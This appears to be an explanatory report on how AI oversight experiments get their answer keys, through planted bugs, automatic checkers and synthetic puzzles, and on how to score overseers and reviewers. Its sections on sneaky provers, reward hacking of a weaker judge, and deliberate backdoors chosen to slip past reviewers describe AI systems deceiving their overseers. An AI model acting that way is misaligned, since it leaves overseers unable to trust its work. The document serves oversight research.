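# Testing AI oversight on tasks with built-in answers: planted flaws, automatic checkers and synthetic puzzles

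## Why researchers build the answer into the task

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people, or weaker AI models they trust, judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. It is needed because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, using scores from a human rater or a model that imitates one. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the work is too long or too technical for the rater to judge, training can favor outputs that look right but are wrong.

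Researchers have proposed several ways to help the overseer, the person or weaker model that has to reach a verdict. Most of the experiments test critique, debate or prover-verifier games.

A critic is a model that writes comments pointing out errors in a piece of work, which the overseer reads before giving a verdict. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) base the use of critics on the assumption that a flaw, such as a bug in a program, is easier to confirm once reported than to find.

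*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines a debate as two AI agents answering a question and taking turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the winning strategy.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced a game in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to get a weaker, trusted verifier to accept its answer, while the verifier learns what it can check for itself. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapted the game to language models by training the prover in two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky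 prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### The missing answer key

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether debate works, so it has two models argue about a difficult piece of research and a judge pick a side. The experiment has no result unless someone can tell whether the judge picked correctly. But if someone can, the research was within human judgment, and the experiment did not test oversight of work that people can't judge themselves. The laboratory lacks an answer key (also known as ground truth), which is a record of what is correct, used to score the overseer's verdicts.

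Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, though it may still be easy to judge. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, where reliable answers are most lacking. Their leading example is deciding whether a body of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe. Researchers can't wait to see whether the system proves safe in use, because that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm.

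If researchers used even a careful panel's grades as the answer key, the key would omit any flaw the panel missed. If the overseer caught such a flaw, the researchers would score the catch as a false alarm, and if the overseer missed it too, they would score the miss as a correct acceptance. An oversight method could lose points for being better than the panel, and the researchers would have no way to notice.

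Experimenters choose a task they know the answer to and withhold that answer from the overseer. This is meant to simulate overseeing superhuman work, where nobody knows the answer. How well it does so depends a great deal on where the answer came from.

### Getting the answer from someone better placed

Experts are an obvious source of correct answers. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called "sandwiching", in which a model is more capable at the task than the people who must oversee it but less capable than a group of experts available to the researchers. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it would with training from professional software engineers. In another, people fluent in only one of two languages try to do the same with a translation model.

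Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a protocol in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts may use any technique they like, including questioning the unreliable model, but they may not use help from the experts or anything the experts have already written. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then grade the outcome, and the researchers revise the oversight method and run the cycle again. The researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt without expert grading, since no expert grading will exist for superhuman work.

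Experts are expensive, but Bowman and colleagues allow researchers to do without them by choosing a task with ready-made labels, such as a multiple-choice exam. Researchers can also create the overseer's disadvantage artificially. In one of the two tasks that Bowman and colleagues chose, participants acting as overseers had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. An ordinary educated reader with the whole story and enough time can fill the expert's role, so a trustworthy answer key is easy to obtain.

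Small details can undermine a sandwiching experiment. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants from each task because that person, working alone, outperformed the model, and sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the unaided participant. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question. This helped people discover which strategies worked, but it removed the need to judge when a method had become reliable enough to trust, which Bowman and colleagues call a major difficulty of real oversight.

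Another objection to weakening an overseer by withholding text is that a debater can help a judge who hasn't read the story simply by quoting the right passage. This is different from helping a judge who can see everything and still can't tell whether the work is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) draw this distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and the judge in their experiments sees the whole problem and the whole proposed answer. They chose coding and logic problems because correctness is easiest to measure directly there, so they could check the judge's verdicts against a known answer.

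Expert labels are also limited by the experts' own ability, and oversight research is mainly interested in models that exceed it. In an appendix, Cotra asks how to verify success once a model is better than all humans at some fuzzy task, such as picking stocks. Cotra tentatively replies that techniques that have worked across many domains, and for overseers at several levels of ability, would probably keep working slightly past the best human. A sandwiching experiment cannot check this extrapolation.

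### Three ways to construct the answer

In a constructed-answer task, the way researchers build the task determines the correct answer, so nobody has to grade the finished work. Researchers mainly do this by planting a flaw, using a program as the judge, or generating a puzzle backwards from its solution. These methods differ in how much the researcher knows about the correct answer.

Researchers can plant a flaw in work that has been accepted as sound. For example, a program might admit customers to a site if `age >= 18`. If a researcher changes the condition to `age > 18`, the program turns away everyone who is exactly 18. The researcher knows that the program is wrong, on which line, and why. This is the most detailed kind of answer key, because it lets the researcher check the overseer's reasons as well as its verdict. An overseer might reject the program because of an imaginary problem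 in another line, and so reach the right verdict by luck. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) observes that right-or-wrong labels cannot expose such cases.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this construction on a large scale at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that a model had written. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as though they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. To keep the bugs from being too easy, contractors were told to confirm that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

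McAleese and colleagues build in the answer because they see several problems with having people rate critiques of unmodified work. Raters are swayed by style, struggle to verify obscure claims, and may overlook an important problem that the critique also missed. Many answers contain no serious flaw, so researchers learn little from the ratings. With a recorded bug, the rater can check whether the critique mentioned it.

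The overseer must not see the original program, the record of the change, or any trace left by the editing (a construction artifact). If a comment above the altered line still reads "18 and over", for example, the overseer can spot the mismatch without understanding the program. The answer key also covers only the altered line, so the rest of the program could contain errors missed by whoever accepted it before the edit.

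A researcher can give a model a task without planting any flaws and score its answer with a programmatic verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. For example, the task might be to find the price of 12 pens when three pens cost $2. The verifier compares the model's final answer with the correct one, $8. A solution that gives $6 fails, and the researcher learns that the final answer is wrong but not which step caused the error. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out still gives $8 and passes.

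Kirchner and colleagues use a key of this kind for school mathematics problems. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known answer, regardless of the steps before it. For programming problems, the verifier is usually a suite of tests, each an input with its expected output. Elasky and colleagues use one such collection, along with a set of visual puzzles in which an answer is correct only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. The overseer may see the problem and the proposed answer, but the expected outputs and the verifier must stay hidden, because an overseer who could run the verifier would not need to judge the answer.

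One attraction of these tasks is that their errors are natural flaws, which a model made while trying to get the answer right.

A researcher can choose a solution first and then write a puzzle that it solves. For example, the researcher might make *a* true, *b* false and *c* true, then write three conditions that these values satisfy: "*a* or *b*", "not *b* or not *c*", and "not *a* or *c*". The model is given the conditions but not the values, and is asked for an assignment that meets all three. If it answers that all three letters are true, the second condition fails. The researcher then knows that the answer is wrong and which condition it breaks, though not where the model's reasoning went wrong.

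Setting *a* false, *b* true and *c* false also meets all three conditions, so grading against an answer key with only the original values would mark a correct answer wrong. Researchers have to check proposed answers against the conditions or prove that a puzzle has only one solution.

Saunders and colleagues used larger logic puzzles of this type, as well as addition of six-digit numbers. They wrote programs that could produce a correct answer and recognize a valid criticism of a wrong one. A valid criticism named a condition the puzzle answer didn't satisfy or, for addition, gave the position of a wrong digit and its correct value. Researchers can apply the same principle to artificial networks of claims and evidence whose truth they fix in advance.

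Unlike every kind of borrowed label, backward generation doesn't require anyone to be able to solve the puzzle. A computer can choose a solution and then write a formula with thousands of variables around it, and the answer key is as certain as it would be with three. But checking a proposed solution is mechanical, so an overseer with a computer and the full list of conditions would not need any help. To make the puzzle a test of oversight, researchers must withhold the solution and the generating program, and often also restrict the overseer's time, tools or view of the puzzle.

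### Scoring the overseer

An answer key lets researchers count how often the overseer is right. Four measures are common in this literature. The detection rate, often called "recall", is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all items that the overseer judges correctly. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed.

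In a hypothetical test, an overseer reviews 200 programs, half of them with a planted flaw. It catches 70 of the 100 flaws and wrongly flags 20 of the 100 sound programs. Its accuracy is (70 + 80) / 200, or 75%, and its precision is 70 / 90, or 78%. The same overseer could then review 10,000 programs, of which only 2% are flawed, while still catching 70% of the flaws and wrongly flagging 20% of the sound programs.

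| | Half flawed | 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 10,000 |
| Flawed programs | 100 | 200 |
| Flaws caught | 70 | 140 |
| Sound programs wrongly flagged | 20 | 1,960 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| Precision | 78% | 7% |

The overseer has not become any worse, yet about 14 alarms in 15 are now false. The reason is that sound programs outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so a modest false-alarm rate applied to the large group swamps a good detection rate applied to the small one. In symbols, with *p* for the share of items that are flawed, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

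precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the second column, this gives a precision of 0.014 / 0.210, or about 7%. Catching every flaw would raise precision only to about 9%. The overseer would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 1.4% for half of the alarms to be real at the original detection rate.

Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even a detector that flags all 20 must wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

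Accuracy doesn't show any of this, and in the table it even goes up. An overseer who approved all 10,000 programs unread would score 98%. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one program in 100 is vulnerable and declaring them all secure is 99% accurate. On a balanced test, approving everything no longer scores well, but flagging everything can still look good on some measures. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on finding security holes in code, considers a detector that does this on a test set of 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones. Its detection rate is 100% and its precision is 50%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

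Elasky and colleagues avoid plain accuracy because a judge who leans toward one verdict can score well when that verdict is usually right. They compute the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, once for the answers judged correct and once for those judged incorrect, and average the two. This removes most of the reward for a default verdict, but the average still depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. For the overseer in the table, it falls from about 0.75 to about 0.50 as the mix changes.

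Researchers still have good reason to build tests in which half the items are flawed. If flaws are rare, most of the overseer's effort goes to sound items, and the estimate of the detection rate is based on only a few cases. A balanced test measures both rates with fewer items, and anyone who knows the true share of flawed work can put those rates into the formula. For AI output on hard tasks, though, that share is usually unknown, and a balanced test can't measure it because the researchers chose how many items would be flawed.

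Such a test also tends to be too small to measure precisely the low false-alarm rates that matter when flaws are rare. An overseer who wrongly flags none of 100 sound programs could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%. If 2% of programs had flaws and the overseer caught 70% of them, a 3% false-alarm rate would make about two-thirds of all alarms false.

The formula also assumes that both rates stay the same when the share of flawed programs changes. That may be reasonable when the reviewer is software, but it is doubtful for people, since a reviewer who expects a flaw in every second program has more reason to keep looking than one who expects a flaw in every fiftieth. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, thought most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

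## Experiments in which reviewers look for planted flaws

Medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts more than 20 years before AI developers began planting bugs in code. Their editors wanted to know how much peer reviewers miss, and they could not learn this from ordinary reviews because nobody has a full list of a manuscript's flaws. A reviewer who reports two problems may have found every flaw or only a small fraction of them.

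### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference. Just over half of the reviewers sent back a report, and on average they commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

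Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took three published papers, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

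In a later analysis of the trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some of the rise may be because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed. On the second paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the control group about two, but by the third paper the difference was no longer statistically significant.

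The altered papers were poor enough to deserve rejection, and 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejecting the first one, although they had found fewer than a third of its major errors. Nine errors give a reviewer many chances to notice that something is wrong. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of noticing each error would notice at least one of the nine 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹), but would miss the error 70% of the time if the paper had only one.

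Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper, which would make the measured detection rate too low. This can't fully explain the low rate, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns participants to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another experiment, in which 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to realize that its results did not support its conclusions.

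The *BMJ* reviewers knew that they were in a study. They may have tried harder because someone was watching, or less hard because no real publication depended on them. A few found by searching the literature that the test papers came from published articles. Some then assumed that the work must be good, while others realized that errors had been added and looked harder for them. Building the test from published articles therefore affected how these reviewers worked. Godlee's trial included a group of reviewers who did not know about the study. Pooled with an otherwise identical group who did know, they found an average of 1.9 weaknesses, about as many as everyone else, so the knowledge probably made little difference there.

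### CriticGPT and the bugs it was trained on

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs to train and test a critic called CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. CriticGPT is far behind current models, so the experiment is now interesting mainly for its method.

Contractors inserted bugs into answers from ChatGPT, then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code, including one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues trained one model to predict these ratings, then trained another, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the first would score highly.

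Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing which came from a person. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or described bugs that did not exist. The human critiques came from the same pool of contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. When writing critiques, they could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

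CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which lacked the special training, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. After reading the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to their length, since contractors working alone made fewer comments. They also thought that contractors sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and that some of the bugs were hard to spot.

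The length of critiques matters because a critic can catch more planted bugs just by complaining about more things. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to mention the planted bug but also more likely to include imaginary ones, and that models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but still many more than people did. The contractors did best on this trade-off when they edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments. The edited critiques covered about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false claims.

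The rule that a critic model had to miss each bug at least once in three attempts probably put the models at a disadvantage, although McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce it. A critic that catches a certain bug half the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of missing it at least once in three attempts. For a bug it catches nine times in ten, the chance is 27% (1 − 0.9³). The rule therefore removes many of the bugs that are easy for a critic model, but there was no equivalent rule for bugs that were easy for people.

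McAleese and colleagues also tested whether the editing left detectable traces by training classifiers to label code as altered or unaltered. Small classifiers did poorly. Larger ones did steadily better, which could mean that they understood the code or that they picked up subtler traces. A critic must point to the bug itself, so it can't pass by recognizing an edited style. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

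#### Planted bugs and bugs that someone had already caught

A second set of test cases consisted of ChatGPT programming answers with natural flaws. A contractor had rated each answer poorly during ordinary work and pointed out a clear error. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these answers to human ones 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than on planted bugs.

The difference in results cannot be attributed to planting alone, because the planted and natural bugs also differed in difficulty. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as one would expect, because the set included only bugs that a contractor had already found. Separating the effects of planting and difficulty requires matched comparisons of planted and natural flaws.

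There is better evidence that planting bugs affected what CriticGPT learned. Relative to ChatGPT, the basic version of CriticGPT did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They acknowledge that the planted bugs are "quite different" from the errors language models naturally make, and suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might produce errors closer to a model's own.

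Even so, the planted bugs were useful for training. Critics trained only on unaltered code did worse on both sets of bugs, according to an automated version of the ratings. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no recorded bug to refer to, which gave the critic a less reliable signal to learn from. They used altered ChatGPT answers rather than an existing collection of bugs because the altered answers still look like ChatGPT's code, which the critic would have to review in practice.

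#### Tests without planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

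The 24% refers only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, so the critiques did not necessarily quadruple the number of flaws found. If CriticGPT had reported a problem in one answer out of four, for example, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all the answers, the same as without it. The critiques did direct reviewers to answers worth a second look. But there was no answer key for these answers, so if a contractor accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique, that would have counted as a success.

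McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to the same competition programming problem, one that passed the problem's test suite and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not help significantly. The researchers had generated a great many solutions to find pairs that were difficult for people, and they suspect that a single critique was too little effort by comparison. The early version also lacked the search method that the final version used to improve its critiques, so its results are not exactly comparable with the main ones. Still, success with planted bugs did not carry over to the natural, hard-to-spot flaws in these incorrect solutions.

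#### Later critics

The code in the CriticGPT experiments was usually short and confined to one file. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described a successor that reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside OpenAI. It works much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines, and over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. But developers can only react to comments it makes, so these reactions don't measure how many bugs it misses. Trębacz also warned that developers may come to rely on it too much, and that models may learn to game its checks.

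Another approach is to measure whether criticism improves the finished work. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small critic models gave strategic advice to larger coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code with little supervision. The advice raised six agents' solve rates on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, by 5.6% to 16.0%. This approach requires no planted flaws, because tests show whether an agent has solved a problem. But it measures the value of the advice as a whole, and an agent may benefit from a suggestion to try something else even if the critic has misdiagnosed the error.

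### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to look for problems, whereas someone using a coding agent mainly wants to finish the task and has to decide how much checking is enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers in this position. Each completed six short Python tasks with an agent whose first attempt the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment revealed the problem.

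Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

When the checks failed, participants readily identified the faulty code. They resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which an outcome was available, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks, as the results of Dissanayake and colleagues show:

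| What the program should do | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List the members who checked into each class | Drops members from their second class onward | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading listed for a machine, even if it is out of date | 4 of 12 (33%) |
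| Order a waiting list by joining time | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another was made earlier | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Total each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Because the defects varied so much in difficulty, the 39% average depends heavily on which six the researchers chose. They had not noticed this variation when piloting the study. The figure also covers only defective code, so it does not measure how often participants would raise a false alarm about correct code.

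Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In the billing task, neither would necessarily have exposed the defect. Testing a canceled charge would not have exposed it either, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of these they failed to see what it meant, and in another four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

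Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the final code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had left a silent defect in place. Experience was a better guide. The six beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, although these groups are small.

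#### Expecting a flaw

The study also bears on whether a reviewer's detection rate depends on how common flaws seem to be. Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw which of their solutions had really worked, and resolved 51% in the second half. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had completed made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

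A visible failure may have had a similar but short-lived effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

Recchia and colleagues found mixed evidence on the same point while building *FindTheFlaws*. They asked clinicians to assess a language model's answers to 319 medical exam questions, and for the last 170 they added a warning that the model got only 20% of such questions right. After the warning, the clinician who assessed every answer agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often. The other clinicians, who split the questions between them to give second opinions, showed no significant change. The researchers did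 not assign the warning at random, so the two batches may also have differed in difficulty.

#### Does checking for longer help?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer average includes the time they spent repairing the code and testing it again after finding the defect. Noticing an odd result may also have led them to investigate for longer, so the difference isn't good evidence that people should take more time.

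Some evidence suggests that the extra time went into thinking. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading the code or working through the requirements, but they may also have been waiting while the agent made a repair.

Spending more time was clearly not enough by itself to resolve the defects. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on average on the class-time task, where only one in 12 resolved the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine in 12 did. Similarly, training in the *BMJ* trial increased the number of errors that reviewers found, at least temporarily, but had no significant effect on how long they took. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports averages of about 117 minutes per paper for trained reviewers and 109 for the control group.

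An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people different amounts of time and recording when they first recognize the defect. Without such an experiment, the five-minute difference is weak evidence that reviews should be longer, and knowing what to test seems to matter more than the length of the review.

### Finding the error as well as rejecting the work

The *BMJ* reviewers often rejected a bad paper after finding only a few of its faults. They would get full credit if graded only on whether their verdict was right. With a record of each flaw, researchers can also check which ones a reviewer found. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to supply such records for difficult material. It consists of five datasets, whose flawed solutions come from different sources.

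| Dataset | Subject | How Recchia and colleagues obtained the flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | A model inserted an error into an expert's solution, and the researchers checked and revised the result |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | A model drafted an argument for a wrong answer, and experts usually rewrote it to make the error subtler |
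| Python650 | Competition programming | A model inserted a bug into a correct human program, and tests confirmed that the program failed |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | A model made the errors while trying to answer, and clinicians explained them |
| CELS | Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Models argued for both answers to each question, and experts marked the faulty sentences |

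The first three datasets contain planted flaws. The errors in Adversarial MedQA occurred naturally, and those in CELS arose because half of the arguments had to defend the wrong answer. The answer keys for these two datasets depend on expert judgment, which is fallible. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer. In CELS, they left out sentences on which the experts disagreed.

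Overseers are much less likely to succeed by guessing or by rejecting everything if they have to locate the flaw. Suppose one step of a ten-step solution is wrong. An overseer who guesses has a 50% chance of giving the right verdict but only a 10% chance of naming the flawed step. An overseer who rejects everything will detect every flawed solution, but if it chooses a step at random, it will name the flawed one only 10% of the time.

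In early 2025, Recchia and colleagues compared five language models on both tasks. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at finding the first error. Scoring only the verdicts would have made the three models look about equally suitable as overseers.

Human experts showed a similar gap in one version of the programming task, where they judged arguments about whether a program was correct. Their verdicts were right 92% of the time, but their explanations of what was wrong with the faulty arguments matched the recorded explanation only 60% of the time. That figure fell to 26% for the hardest cases, which were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons.

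Those lower scores don't all represent failures to find the error. A language model decided whether two explanations described the same problem, and an argument may have more than one flaw. The location of a planted error can also be uncertain. When the researchers gave a model both the correct and the flawed versions of the science solutions, it named the same first error as the experts only 74% of the time, compared with 93% for Modified TheoremQA. A score of 70% on the science solutions may therefore be close to the best possible.

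A critic asked to locate errors can also use the tactic that McAleese and colleagues observed, making so many complaints that one of them is likely to be right. Asking for the first error prevents this because it allows only one answer. If a critic may list any number of problems, researchers also have to count the reported problems that don't exist.

### Accidental bugs and backdoors

McAleese and colleagues had a contractor plant bugs to represent accidental mistakes that a model might make while trying to write good code. Oversight researchers also worry about sabotage. In the OpenAI article *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that AI-written code may introduce severe bugs and vulnerabilities "whether accidentally or intentionally".

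A backdoor is a flaw that a program's author adds on purpose, hoping the reviewer will approve the program. It has a trigger, a particular input chosen by the author that makes the program misbehave. For example, a login page might let in anyone who enters a certain phrase. A backdoor may cause no trouble until someone supplies the trigger, whereas an accidental bug shows up wherever the mistake matters. The class-time program goes wrong whenever two classes are back to back, and the people using the schedule would soon notice.

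Rarity alone does not distinguish deliberate flaws from accidental ones, since an accidental bug may appear only on February 29. A reviewer who finds a suspicious line may be unable to tell whether someone wrote it that way on purpose.

Accidental bugs don't depend on who will review the code, so an average detection rate over many typical bugs reasonably summarizes how well a reviewer will do. A saboteur, however, can choose a flaw that the reviewer is likely to miss. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects overall, but a saboteur who knew the results would have chosen something like the back-to-back classes, which only one participant in 12 fixed. Researchers therefore study backdoors separately, in games where one player inserts them and another tries to find them.

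## Experiments in which a program holds the answer key

If a program can grade a task, researchers can use the mistakes a model makes on its own instead of planting flaws. Automatic grading also takes so little effort that researchers can repeat it throughout a model's training to see whether an overseer still catches mistakes as the model changes.

### Comparing two verdicts

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, built an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. A solver model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, ending in a marked final answer. An answer checker grades that answer against the reference answer. A weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem and the solution but not the grade, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers compare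 the judge's verdicts with the checker's grades.

During training, the solver's reward is the share of eight judge votes in its favor. The checker's grades do not affect the reward, because developers who had such grades could train on them directly and would not need a judge.

Suppose a solver produces 1,000 solutions, 700 of them with the right answer. Training then makes it more persuasive without making it any better at mathematics. The results might look like this:

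| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 650 of 700 | 690 of 700 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 150 of 300 | 250 of 300 |
| Solutions accepted (the solver's reward) | 80% | 94% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Judge's detection rate | 50% | 17% |

The answer checker shows that the solver has not improved and that the judge now misses five of every six wrong answers. Someone who saw only the reward would think the training was going well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting the grader's errors.

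Kenton and colleagues track it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the two sets of verdicts always agree, around 0 if the judge's verdicts carry no information, and −1 if they are always wrong. With *a* and *b* for the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *c* and *d* for the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects:

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

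In the example, it falls from 0.49 to 0.29. Unlike accuracy, the MCC gives a judge almost no credit for approving nearly everything.

### What a pass proves

A final-answer checker tests only whether the model's answer equals the reference answer, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. For this comparison, Kirchner and colleagues used SymPy, a symbolic algebra program that can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number.

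Kenton and colleagues tell the judge to rule only on the final answer, not on the reasoning, which makes the judge's job harder. Finding a false step doesn't show that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Debate is supposed to spare a weak judge that work by letting a critic point to a single flaw, so final-answer grading removes some of the advantage that the experiment is meant to measure.

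Passing a test suite shows only that a program gives the expected output for the inputs in the suite. A typical suite covers a few dozen inputs, while a function that takes two whole numbers between one and a million has a trillion possible inputs. Failing a test is more conclusive, because one wrong output shows that the program is wrong, provided that the test itself is right. The "incorrect" labels in a coding experiment are therefore more reliable than the "correct" ones.

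A proof checker offers much more certainty. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker verifies that each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. A proof that passes covers every case of the theorem, even if there are infinitely many, so no input is left untested. The checker could still have a bug. A proof could also rely on an extra assumption or a placeholder for a missing step, but Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof.

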